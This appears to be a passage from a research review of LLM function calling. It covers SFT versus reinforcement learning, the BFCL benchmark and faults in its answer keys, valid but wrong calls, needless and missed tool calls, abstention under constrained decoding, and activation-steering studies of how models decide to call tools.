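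Qian and colleagues report that reinforcement learning gave gains of 17% over the original models and 15% over supervised training. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 42.0% to 58.4%, while supervised training on the same 4,000 examples lowered it to 36.5%. Llama-3.2-3B scored about 44% with either method.

Laskar and colleagues compared supervised training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on six Qwen3 models and three datasets. For the supervised training they used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. When the test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, supervised training with LoRA was best in 15 of 18 cases and never did worse than the untrained model. Conventional fine-tuning of all the weights, which they tried at one model size, did worse than the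 untrained model on two of the three datasets. Part of the advantage that earlier studies found for reinforcement learning may therefore come from comparing it with a form of supervised training that damages the model.

When the test came from a different dataset, GRPO did better in 29 of 54 cases, but by less than a point on average. The difference varied greatly from case to case. The next table shows the percentage of exactly correct responses on APIGen's test examples after training on another dataset, either Glaive or ToolACE ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning).

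| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Glaive, SFT | Glaive, GRPO | ToolACE, SFT | ToolACE, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 66.0 | 45.5 | 70.9 | 65.0 | 46.8 |
| 1.7B | 68.1 | 43.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| 4B | 76.6 | 68.4 | 79.2 | 75.5 | 41.4 |
| 8B | 75.3 | 74.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| 14B | 77.8 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| 32B | 78.3 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 57.0 |

In the Glaive columns, imitation seems to copy the dataset's habits. In Glaive, 73% of the examples need no call and none needs several at once, while more than half of APIGen's examples need several. Small models that imitated Glaive did badly on APIGen's requests, but those trained on Glaive with GRPO did not. The ToolACE columns show the reverse, as GRPO lowered the 4B model's score by 35 points and the 32B model's by 21. Laskar and colleagues recommend mixing the datasets, which gave good results with every method. Like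 Qian and colleagues, they rewarded models for matching reference calls, so the study doesn't show how imitation compares with training on real outcomes.

### New tools and new names

Users can connect a model to tools that didn't exist when it was trained, so scores on familiar tools are weak evidence of general skill. Qian and colleagues trained models by rewarding calls that matched the examples, one step at a time. They then gave the models a web search tool and questions that took several steps, and scored only the answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.0% correctly after reinforcement learning with GRPO, compared with 69.6% before any of this training and 30.4% after supervised training on the same examples. Reinforcement learning improved this model's accuracy only slightly, while supervised training reduced it by more than half.

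Renaming tools is a more direct test of whether a model has learned to read their descriptions. A model that has instead memorised what functions called `fetch_data` usually do should fail when that name is replaced with a random string. Lin and colleagues replaced the function and argument names in a benchmark with random strings but left the descriptions, which contained all the information needed, unchanged. The score of xLAM-1B, a small model trained on APIGen's data, dropped sharply.

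The scores of Lin and colleagues' own models, called Hammer, dropped much less. During training, the researchers had replaced function and argument names with random strings in both the schemas and the correct calls, so that the models could use only the descriptions to choose. This masking slowed learning on the benchmark that supplied the training examples but helped on a different one. It also seems to help with ordinary names in an unfamiliar style. The researchers applied their full method, masking plus the examples with no right function, to a DeepSeek coding model from the same family as the one behind xLAM-7B. On the NexusRaven benchmark, it scored 93.8 for choosing functions, against 54.1 for xLAM-7B. It did somewhat worse than xLAM-7B on another benchmark, API-Bank.

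However, a drop in scores after renaming isn't proof of memorisation, because a good name carries information. *Live API-Bench* (2025) reports that names like "func" plus a number slightly lowered scores on one dataset and caused severe failures on two others. Human programmers would struggle with such names too. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for analysing satellite images, keeps the meaning when it renames tools, for example by changing `compute_vegetation_mask` to `derive_vegetation_mask`.

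Another safeguard is to measure how much renaming lowers performance on tasks that the model can't have memorised. *ALIAS* (2026) did this for formal software specifications rather than tool calls, and found that renaming lowered a Qwen model's correctness by 4.9 points even on tasks it had never seen. Only a larger drop than that baseline would point to memory. Lin and colleagues' experiment has a rougher control of the same kind. Hammer was tested with the same random names as xLAM-1B and its performance fell far less, so the descriptions must have contained enough information to choose the right function.

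## How is a single call judged right or wrong?

Most tests of tool calling compare the model's call with an answer key. The best known is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the university group behind Gorilla. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, say no standard test existed before theirs because it is hard to decide when a call is valid and to collect varied real-world functions. Executing every call would take thousands of working tools, so for most single calls BFCL compares the call's structure with that of a correct one.

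### Four calls for one request

An abstract syntax tree represents a piece of code by its structure. For a function call, the tree has the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument, with the argument's name and value. Spacing, the style of quotation marks and the order of named arguments all drop out. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, describe how BFCL's checker compares such trees. In outline, it works like this:

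1. Parse the model's output. If it doesn't parse, the call is wrong.
2. Compare the function's name with the name in the answer key.
3. Check that the call has every argument in the key and no unexpected ones.
4. Check that each value has the right type, such as a number or a string.
5. Look for each value in the key's list of accepted values.

A call that fails any step gets no credit. Take a request shortened from one in BFCL: "Calculate the sales tax on a purchase of $30.45 in Chicago, Illinois." Suppose that the answer key reads as follows:

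```json
{"calculate_sales_tax": {
   "purchase_amount": [30.45],
   "city": ["Chicago", "CHI"],
   "state": ["Illinois", "IL"]}}
```

Here are four calls that a model might make. All of them name the right function and supply all three arguments.

| Call | Amount | City | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.45 | "CHI" | "IL" | right |
| B | "30.45" | "Chicago" | "Illinois" | wrong at step 4: the amount is a string |
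| C | 34.05 | "Chicago" | "Illinois" | wrong at step 5: the amount isn't in the list |
| D | 30.45 | "Chicago, Illinois" | "Illinois" | wrong at step 5: the city isn't in the list |

Call B breaks the schema, so constrained decoding would have prevented it. Call C fits the schema but would charge the customer the wrong tax. Call D is reasonable. A person would understand it, and a real tax calculator might accept it, depending on its code. It is marked wrong only because whoever wrote the answer key didn't think of that spelling.

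### The rest of the leaderboard

BFCL has had four versions, which are listed on Gorilla's package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The first contained single requests like the one above. Some offer the model one function and others several, and some require parallel calls, meaning several calls in one response. The full sales-tax request asks about three cities, so it needs three calls, which may come in any order because none depends on another's result. Version 2 added "live" data, with functions contributed by companies and open-source developers.

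BFCL's evaluation software has also scored some calls by running them. According to *LoopTool* (2025), version 3 did this for some of its 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn cases. This method can accept two differently worded calls that do the same thing.

In the irrelevance part, the model gets a function that can't serve the request and should call nothing. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that one model, asked to "find out about traffic laws in Texas", called `lawsuit_search`, whose name overlaps with the topic. Three models fine-tuned on different synthetic datasets made this kind of mistake on 6, 11 and 17 of 240 requests. When a request needed several calls to several functions, the same models made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, in 5.5%, 10% and 36% of cases.

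The multi-turn part, added in version 3, simulates environments such as a file system and compares their state after the model's calls with the state that the reference calls would produce. Version 4 added "agentic" tasks, in which the model searches the web or uses a memory to store and retrieve information. The overall score is a weighted average. EvalScope's *bfcl_v4*, a documentation page for an open-source evaluation toolkit, lists the weights as 40% for the agentic part, 30% for multi-turn, and 10% each for live calls, non-live calls and irrelevance (which it labels "hallucination"). *bfcl guide*, a set of personal notes, reports the same weights in the benchmark's source code.

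Published scores confirm them. LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page on a site that tracks model results, lists several models' component scores from Berkeley's leaderboard. All four models below used their native function-calling interface, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | Non-live | Live | Irrelevance | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 (thinking) | 87.56 | 80.90 | 84.96 | 68.00 | 77.50 | 55.70 | 72.38 |
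| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 88.27 | 78.46 | 79.43 | 58.87 | 82.50 | 53.98 | 69.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.85 | 70.39 | 79.42 | 28.12 | 75.50 | 45.81 | 55.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.77 | 82.01 | 76.37 | 47.87 | 21.50 | 26.67 | 48.71 |

For GLM-4.6, the agentic score is the mean of web search and memory, (77.50 + 55.70) / 2 = 66.60. The overall score is then

0.4 × 66.60 + 0.3 × 68.00 + 0.1 × (87.56 + 80.90 + 84.96) = 72.38

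which matches the published figure. These scores come from the version 4 leaderboard that Berkeley last updated on 12 April 2026, and it was still the current one when LLM Reference retrieved it on 26 October. GLM-4.6 ranked fourth and Grok 4.1 Fast fifth, and the highest version 4 score that LLM Reference records is 77.5. Models released since April are missing, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model is best now.

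The overall score is also a poor guide to single calls. Qwen3-32B beats GLM-4.6 on both kinds of single call but finishes almost 24 points behind overall. The three parts that test single responses account for only 0.6 of those points. When a company advertises a BFCL score, readers need to know which version and part of the benchmark it comes from before judging how well the model writes a call.

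### When the answer key is wrong

There are plenty of real cases like Call D, which was invented. Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, were building software that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to get the call right. They needed to judge calls reliably, so they studied the ones that BFCL's checker had rejected. In one, the model searched for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", and the answer key listed them in the opposite order. In another, the model left out a page number whose documented default was the value in the key. A third gave the date as "15 June" instead of "15th June".

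Some failures came from the checker's code, which had no entry for the standard JSON type "object". When a function took an argument of that type, the checker crashed and marked the call wrong, even if the call matched the answer key exactly.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker and applied both versions to the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat. On 2,351 of BFCL's single-turn cases, the new checker accepted 67 calls that the old one had rejected and rejected 6 that the old one had accepted, so the model's score rose from 84.1% to 86.7%. On APIGen's dataset, for which the old checker wasn't designed, the score rose from 17.4% to 82.3%. The new checker can accept a wrong value, because it allows a differently worded phrase if a small language model rates it as similar enough. Still, the 2.6-point correction is larger than the gap between GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-32B on either kind of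 single call, so gaps that small are weak evidence that one model is better.

A better checker doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed ConFETTI, a set of 506 cases drawn from conversations. GPT-5 flagged suspicious entries, and a person decided on each. The team corrected the expected call in 71 cases. In 86 they had to change the conversation, nearly always because of a date. For example, a user asked to fly on 25 December, and the key required 25 December 2023, although the conversation never mentioned a year. A model that chose another year, or sensibly asked which year the user meant, would have been marked wrong.

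Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), who are also promoting their own benchmark, report a much higher error rate in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. Three experts read the full records of 200 BFCL version 4 tasks attempted by one model and disagreed with the official verdict on 40 (20%). But the failures they describe come from the multi-turn part, where the checker compares whole simulated environments and can fail a model over a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request. The 20% is therefore not an estimate for single calls, on which Agarwal and colleagues' two checkers disagreed about 3% of the time.

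Another language model can judge each call instead, since it can recognise that "IL" means Illinois without a list. Agarwal and colleagues abandoned this method because the judge was expensive, its verdicts varied, and it often passed calls with subtly wrong values, which are the errors that matter most here.

When a call depends on the result of an earlier one, it is doubtful that it has a single right answer. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on chains of up to eight calls. Each tool returned a number computed from its input with constants that the model never saw, so after one mistake the model held a different number from the one in the answer key and could not work out the right one. None of the 869 calls that models made after a mistake matched the key. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same outputs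 by whether each call correctly continued from the number the model actually held. By that standard, two models were 15% and 32% less likely to make a right call after a mistake than before one. Both figures have wide uncertainty, but most of the apparent collapse came from the scoring.

### Learning the test

BFCL's questions are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) describes how to avoid this by generating new functions and tasks for the test. Even with these unfamiliar tools, models almost never called a function that didn't exist. Such calls made up 2.4% of one model's errors and 0.0% of the other six models'. Models more often had trouble keeping track of the values that earlier calls had established.

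Another safeguard is to search the training data for the test questions. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) describes such a search for a benchmark and a training set built on the same government services. None of the 145 test requests appeared word for word among the 1,781 training tasks. A word-for-word search misses paraphrases, though, so reworded versions of the requests may still have been in the training data. Most of the functions in the answer key (135 of 217) also occur in the training answers.

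A model can also learn a benchmark's conventions from legitimate training examples. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) split BFCL into training and test parts and tested only how well models filled in the arguments. The open model Qwen3-8B rose from 46.5% to 69.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the training part. With the paper's further methods it reached 73.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, a far stronger model in general, which had only three examples in its prompt. Some of the gain is surely real skill at filling in arguments, but some is probably familiarity with how BFCL's answers are written, which doesn't help users.

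### Valid orders for the wrong food

Errors in the answer key make some right calls look wrong. But models also write many calls that are valid but plainly wrong, and several studies from 2026 measure how often this happens.

Li (2026, *When JSON Is Not Enough*) built OrderBench, a test with 300 restaurant orders and a menu of seven items. The model turns each order into a JSON object and marks it as accepted, rejected for safety or in need of clarification. For example, thirty orders contain an allergen conflict, and thirty ask for something that isn't on the menu. Li ran four open models with and without an enforced schema. Every output was valid when the schema was enforced. In the table, "exactly right" means the status, items and recorded constraints all matched the key, and "unsafe" means the model accepted an order it should have stopped.

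| Model, schema enforced | Valid | Exactly right | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Qwen3 made two mistakes that no schema could have caught. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", it ordered two with avocado. When another customer wanted no dairy but also asked for cheese sauce on the fries, it accepted the order instead of stopping it.

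The "exactly right" column understates how well the models would serve a restaurant, because an order fails even if the model only omits a default size. The best model passed only 37% of the orders that conflicted with a customer's diet (11 of 30), but it gave the wrong status in only four of all 300 cases. So in at least 15 of those 19 failures, it correctly declined to accept the order and got some other detail wrong, such as how it recorded the customer's constraints. The unsafe column is the better measure of harm. Li wrote the orders from templates and used a single prompt, so the rates don't predict how any real ordering system would do.

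Yu and colleagues looked for the features that make arguments hard to fill in. Their benchmark, ParamBench, takes the choice of tool out of the test. The model receives the tool's schema, an instruction and the results of earlier calls, and it has to supply the arguments. The 1,022 cases come from 81 interfaces for managing cloud networks. A fixed rule sorts them into five levels of difficulty according to three features:

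- how deeply the arguments are nested, such as a list inside an object inside another list;
- whether one argument depends on another, as when `NextHopId` is required only if `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface";
- how many values the model must copy from earlier results, and how deep in those results they lie.

None of these occurs at the lowest level. Dependencies between arguments are a particular problem because developers usually explain them in the written description rather than in the machine-readable part of the schema, so a grammar can't enforce them.

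In a preliminary check of seven frontier models, Yu and colleagues found that only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema. The rest were valid but had at least one wrong value. One wrong value is enough to fail a call, so long calls are hard to get right. If a call has ten arguments and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently, the whole call will be right only 35% of the time. Similarly, before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B filled in 14.7% of ParamBench's test calls without error, but scored 63.7 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit for each correct field. *PluginEval* (2026) describes an equally strict rule, under which a request fails unless every required tool and every argument is right. It sorts the failures into missing arguments, wrong values and errors about time, which is more useful to a developer than the score alone.

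### Which calls are doubtful?

If some valid calls are wrong, it would help to know which ones before running them. A model's own probabilities offer a clue. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested this with BFCL's single-turn Python requests and eight open models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their simplest good measure takes the same loss for each token as Toolformer's filter, the negative logarithm of its probability, and adds it up over the whole call:

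uncertainty = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and is certain of the others, the sum is about 0.51.

An uncertainty measure can be scored by how often it gives a randomly chosen wrong call a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Chance would score 50% and a perfect measure 100%. The sum of logarithms scored 76% when Ye and colleagues pooled all the requests that had an answer. Generating ten more responses and measuring how much they disagreed works well on ordinary questions, but here it did slightly worse, at 72%, because the ten responses hardly differed. The models gave their chosen tokens an average probability of 0.97 in function calls, against 0.71 in answers to general-knowledge questions. Counting only the tokens that involve a real choice, such as names and values, raised the 76% to 78%, but the improvement wasn't statistically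 significant across models.

In the study, one call by Qwen2.5-7B for information about Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* was marked wrong because it included an argument, `year=1882`, that the answer key doesn't contain. The model assigned probabilities near 1 to most tokens in the call, but a lower probability to the word "year". The sculpture is commonly dated to 1882, so the extra argument might have done no harm. Any faults in the answer key also affect the results when uncertainty scores are tested against it.

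A harness could use such a score to hold back the most doubtful calls and ask a person about them. When Ye and colleagues discarded the most uncertain 30% of requests, accuracy rose from just under 92% to 96% on requests with a single function, and from 79% to 86% on requests that needed several calls and came with unneeded functions. But most of the questions to the person would be needless. Out of 400 calls at 92% accuracy, about 32 are wrong. Holding back 120 leaves 280 at 96%, of which about 11 are wrong, so the harness would have stopped roughly 21 wrong calls and 99 right ones. That many needless questions may be acceptable for bank transfers, but hardly for weather reports.

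Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers from which it computes its next token. On the same kind of comparison, the classifier scored 98.6% using the state just before each value, against 91.4% for token probabilities. It was less accurate on other datasets and models, so developers would have to train a new one for each.

### From a stated request to a described interface

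A right call proves less when the prompt already contained more of it. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) tested five models with fewer than two billion parameters on 100 prompts. Each prompt named the tool and listed every argument with its value, so the model only had to put them into JSON. They point out that this tests copying and following instructions more directly than recognising what a user wants. The best result was 79%, and it relied on a parser that cut the JSON out of the surrounding text. Only 5 of the 1,000 raw responses were valid JSON. But of the 271 calls that named the right tool and had all the arguments, only three contained a wrong value. In OrderBench, the models had to work out the values from what a customer said, and three of the four got most orders wrong, although all of them were bigger than any model in Shahriar and Mastoi's test.

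BFCL's single calls lie between these two. The user speaks in ordinary language, so the model has to recognise that "a purchase of $30.45" belongs in `purchase_amount`. In the simplest part, however, the prompt offers only one function, which is always the right one. A high score there, on questions the model hasn't seen, is good evidence that it can map a stated request onto a described interface by finding the function whose description fits, picking the values out of the request and writing them in the expected form. This is the second rung of the ladder, at least for requests that already contain what the call needs.

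Many requests don't state every value the correct call needs. In one of BFCL's longer conversations, the user asks for 150 shares at the current market price. The correct order has a price of 457.23, which the model has to look up with another tool before it can place the order.

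## Does the model know when to call a tool, and what happens inside it?

A model can't know the current price of a share without looking it up. Many requests are less clear-cut. Some models can reliably multiply two three-digit numbers and others can't, so whether the question needs a calculator may depend on the model. A model can go wrong by calling a tool it doesn't need, by answering without a tool when it needs one, or by calling a tool when none of the available ones fits.

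### Needless calls and missed calls

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave 16 models grade-school mathematics problems. Each model first tried every problem eight times without tools, and a problem counted as simple for a model that solved it in at least half of those attempts. When the models were given tools, they used them even on simple problems. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 0.44 and Gemini 3 Pro made 0.86. ReTool-32B, which Feng and colleagues had trained to run code while reasoning, made 3.09.

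The number of tool calls hardly depended on how difficult the problem was. Six models that the researchers used through company APIs averaged 0.53 calls on simple problems and 0.58 on harder ones. In a problem set that included competition problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, and often made none on questions it almost always got wrong.

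Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to rewards that depend only on the final answer, which don't discourage unnecessary calls. When they also rewarded efficiency, two models made 61% and 67% fewer calls and stayed about as accurate. They report that tools lowered accuracy on simple problems, from 98% to 86% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some drop would probably appear even if the tool had no effect, because the same eight attempts seem to have been used both to classify the problems and to measure baseline accuracy, and a few problems will have counted as simple by luck.

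Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted missed calls as well as needless ones. They had four small models answer each question ten times without tools. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question unless all ten of its answers were correct. They then offered a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. The table gives errors as percentages of all questions.

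| Model | Arithmetic: needless | Arithmetic: missed | Facts: needless | Facts: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Altogether, the models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. Under the strict definition of need used here, a model that answers directly and is right nine times in ten has still missed a call, so a looser definition would move some errors from one column to the other. No single bias explains the table, since Qwen3-8B calls the calculator far too often and the search tool slightly too rarely.

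Telling a model to call tools less often doesn't fix this. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built tasks at three levels of difficulty. The arithmetic ranged from 20 + 20 to sums in the trillions, and the factual questions ranged from the capital of France to facts about invented places. With neutral instructions, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, models made fewer calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For Qwen3-4B, each avoided call lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

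### Failing to abstain, and abstaining badly

When no tool fits a request, a model should not call one. It might instead ask a question, admit that it can't help, or make up an answer. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, tested this choice by writing four responses to each request (a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that the model can't help, and a direct answer) and checking which one the model assigned the highest probability. Every request needed a tool, so the direct answer was always made up.

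When prompts contained no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still preferred a tool call in 67% of cases, and xLAM 8x22B, a model specialised for tool calls, did so in 9%. Larger models weren't consistently better, but training helped. After the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model to prefer the right kind of response over a wrong one, its rate of these errors fell from 16% to 1.9%, although its score for ordinary calls on BFCL fell by about four points. An eight-billion-parameter model improved as much without that loss.

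Newer models do better but still sometimes call a tool when none is relevant. Zeng and colleagues found that, on BFCL's irrelevance questions, leading models made a call about 20% of the time and open models 37.5% of the time.

A model can fail the user even when it makes no call. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when they were given one tool from the same subject that couldn't answer the question, such as a lookup for current astronomical data.

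Needless calls explain only part of that drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It could name an anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather tool in the prompt it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that only checked for unwanted calls would give this model about 92%. Grok 4.1 Fast called the tool twice as often but answered every question correctly. Scores fell most when the tool's function was most closely related to the question, which suggests that some models treat the tool's description as a limit on what they may talk about. Adding a one-sentence instruction raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%.

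### When "none" is one item on a list

Constrained decoding can make it harder for a model to decline to call a tool. A developer may restrict the output to a list of valid names, and if the list contains only tools, the model can't decline at all. The obvious fix is to add "None" to the list.

Lee and colleagues, in *The Format Tax*, had warned against applying their results on format constraints to function calling. A different researcher of the same name, Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested that case in August 2026. The test used 200 requests, each in two versions. In one version, the ten tools on offer included a suitable one, and in the other they didn't. The prompt always told the model to answer "None" if nothing fitted. Three small Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean under three conditions:

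- Free: the model writes up to 256 tokens with no constraint.
- Short: the model is still unconstrained, but software stops it at the end of the first line.
- Constrained: the model writes one line, which must be one of the ten tool names or "None".

Earlier comparisons included only the first and last of these, so they couldn't separate the effect of the list from that of a shorter answer. The table shows changes in percentage points, and its last column covers the requests that needed a tool.

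| Model and language | Abstention: stopping at one line | Abstention: adding the list | Abstention: both | Right tool: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

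The models abstained less in five of the six cases, by up to 29.5 points, even though "None" was always available. The fall was statistically significant in four of the five. Masking could cause this by changing which answer is most likely. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 to starting with "None", 0.3 to starting with a tool's name, and 0.5 to starting with "The", as in "The answer is None". Without masking, it will most likely decline. If "The" is forbidden, the probabilities become 0.4 for "None" and 0.6 for the tool, so the decoder picks the tool. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the harm from the constraint rose steeply once forbidden tokens held about half of the probability, but hardly rose below that.

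The smallest model's Korean results show little net effect because a large loss and a large recovery offset each other. The recovery came mostly from the list making answers readable. Across the study, the list turned 698 abstentions from wrong to right. Without it, 545 of these had contained no readable answer, and in none had the scoring rule rejected a correct decision. The list made the models more likely to name a tool, which helped when they needed one and hurt otherwise. The models are tiny by current standards, and the effect was already smaller at four billion parameters.

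### One verb and one vector

The choice between calling a tool and answering directly is unusually easy to study in Qwen3's internal computation, because the model's first token shows the choice: it is either the tag that opens a call or it isn't. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the computation that determines this choice in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*

They needed pairs of prompts that differed as little as possible but led to different choices. In programming tasks, changing one verb was often enough. Qwen3-8B starts a call when asked to "write" a function but answers in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The researchers built 500 such pairs in October 2026, using five verbs of each kind, and kept only pairs in which the verb flipped the choice. The pairs are therefore useful for finding the mechanism, but not for estimating how often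 a verb determines the choice in ordinary use.

A language model processes its input in layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-8B. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of about 4,000 numbers that the layer updates and passes on. Activation patching tests which of these states matters:

1. Run the "write" prompt and save the hidden state at one layer and one token.
2. Run the "discuss" prompt, and at the same layer and token replace its hidden state with the saved one.
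3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model now starts a call.

If patching a state makes the model call the tool, that state carried whatever made the difference. In the early layers, the patch worked at the verb. In later layers, it worked at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its response. At layer 24, patching the last token produced a call on every "discuss" prompt that the researchers had held back for testing.

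A patched state carries everything about the other prompt, including details of the particular task. To isolate what the pairs had in common, Gong and colleagues subtracted the "discuss" state from the "write" state in each of 300 pairs and averaged the differences:

v = average of (h_write − h_discuss)

Here h is the hidden state at the last token in layer 24, and v is the paper's "tool-call vector". Suppose each state has only two numbers, and one pair gives (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0) while another gives (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1). The average is v = (2.5, −0.5). Adding v to a new "discuss" state of (1, 2) gives (3.5, 1.5), and the model continues from that state.

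On the 200 remaining pairs, adding v made the model start a call on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped the call on every "write" prompt. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. The call tag's score averaged 32.28 on "write" prompts and 25.11 on "discuss" prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding v raised the score on "discuss" prompts by 7.39, and subtracting it lowered the score on "write" prompts by 7.48, both slightly more than the gap.

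The vector found in programming tasks, rescaled but with its direction unchanged, also controlled calls to a web search, a database and an email tool in all 300 test pairs. A harder test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations that were 5,000 to 16,000 tokens long, offered at least 16 tools and contained no planted verbs. Adding the vector produced a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have answered in text, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. Random vectors of the same length changed 0.0% and 1.5% of these choices, respectively. Most calls still happened after the subtraction, perhaps because other parts of the hidden state support the call in a long conversation, or because the vector was too short to cancel it.

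### A tendency to call, and what holds it back

Gong and colleagues found that the prompt already creates a tendency to call a tool, and that a verb such as "write" in the user's request mostly leaves this tendency in place rather than triggering the call. They split the fixed part of the prompt into role instructions, tool schemas and a format template, which shows the model how to lay out a call. They then removed parts and measured the probability of a call, both for neutral requests and for requests with verbs such as "discuss".

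| Parts of the prompt present | Neutral request | "Discuss" request |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No format template | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| No tool schemas | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

In the last row, surprisingly, the model was almost certain to start a call even though the prompt described no tool and the user asked for a discussion. The near-zero row is less surprising, because without the template the prompt contains no instruction to use that tag. With the full prompt, the tendency to start a call depended on there being a task. Empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls.

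To see how "discuss" suppresses the call, the researchers approximated the model's internal computation as a sum of many features, each of which is active on certain inputs and pushes the hidden state in a fixed direction. Just before layer 24, features that were more active on "discuss" prompts did about twice as much to separate the two kinds of prompt as those more active on "write" prompts, and they mostly pushed the hidden state away from calling. Switching off only five of the 655,360 features removed a modest share of the effect, raising the call rate on "discuss" prompts from zero to 25.5%.

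The same pattern appeared in all seven models tested, which had between 4 and 24 billion parameters, but it was weaker in some. In IBM's Granite 3.3, subtracting the vector stopped only 35.5% of the calls that followed requests without an explicit verb, compared with 93.1% in Qwen3-8B and 100% in the other five models.

### Choosing between tools

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) applied similar arithmetic to the model's choice of which tool to call. They made a vector for each tool by averaging the hidden states at the last token of the prompt across two or three requests that should lead to that tool. To push the model from tool A towards tool B, they subtracted A's vector from B's and added 0.7 times the difference to the hidden state for a new request.

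With 15 invented tools there are 210 ordered pairs. Steering made eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters write the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of the pairs. Without steering they wrote it in at most 1%, and random vectors of the same length switched no more than three pairs. Most targets didn't suit the request, so these figures measure how well steering controls the name, not whether the call is good. Control weakened with longer lists, and in three models tested with 150 tools, steering produced the full target name only 20% to 25% of the time.

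Researchers can also use tool vectors to predict which tool a request needs, by finding the vector closest to the model's hidden state. A sentence encoder, a separate program that turns a text into a vector and sees only the user's request, predicted the right tool about as well, so the hidden state might contain only the topic of the request and not the model's choice. To separate topic from choice, Wu and colleagues shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed a model's answer to the same request. In Gemma 3 4B, the prediction matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times, which suggests that it picks up the choice. In Qwen 3 4B, it matched each answer 76 times, and in Llama 3.1 8B the difference was too small to pass the researchers' test.

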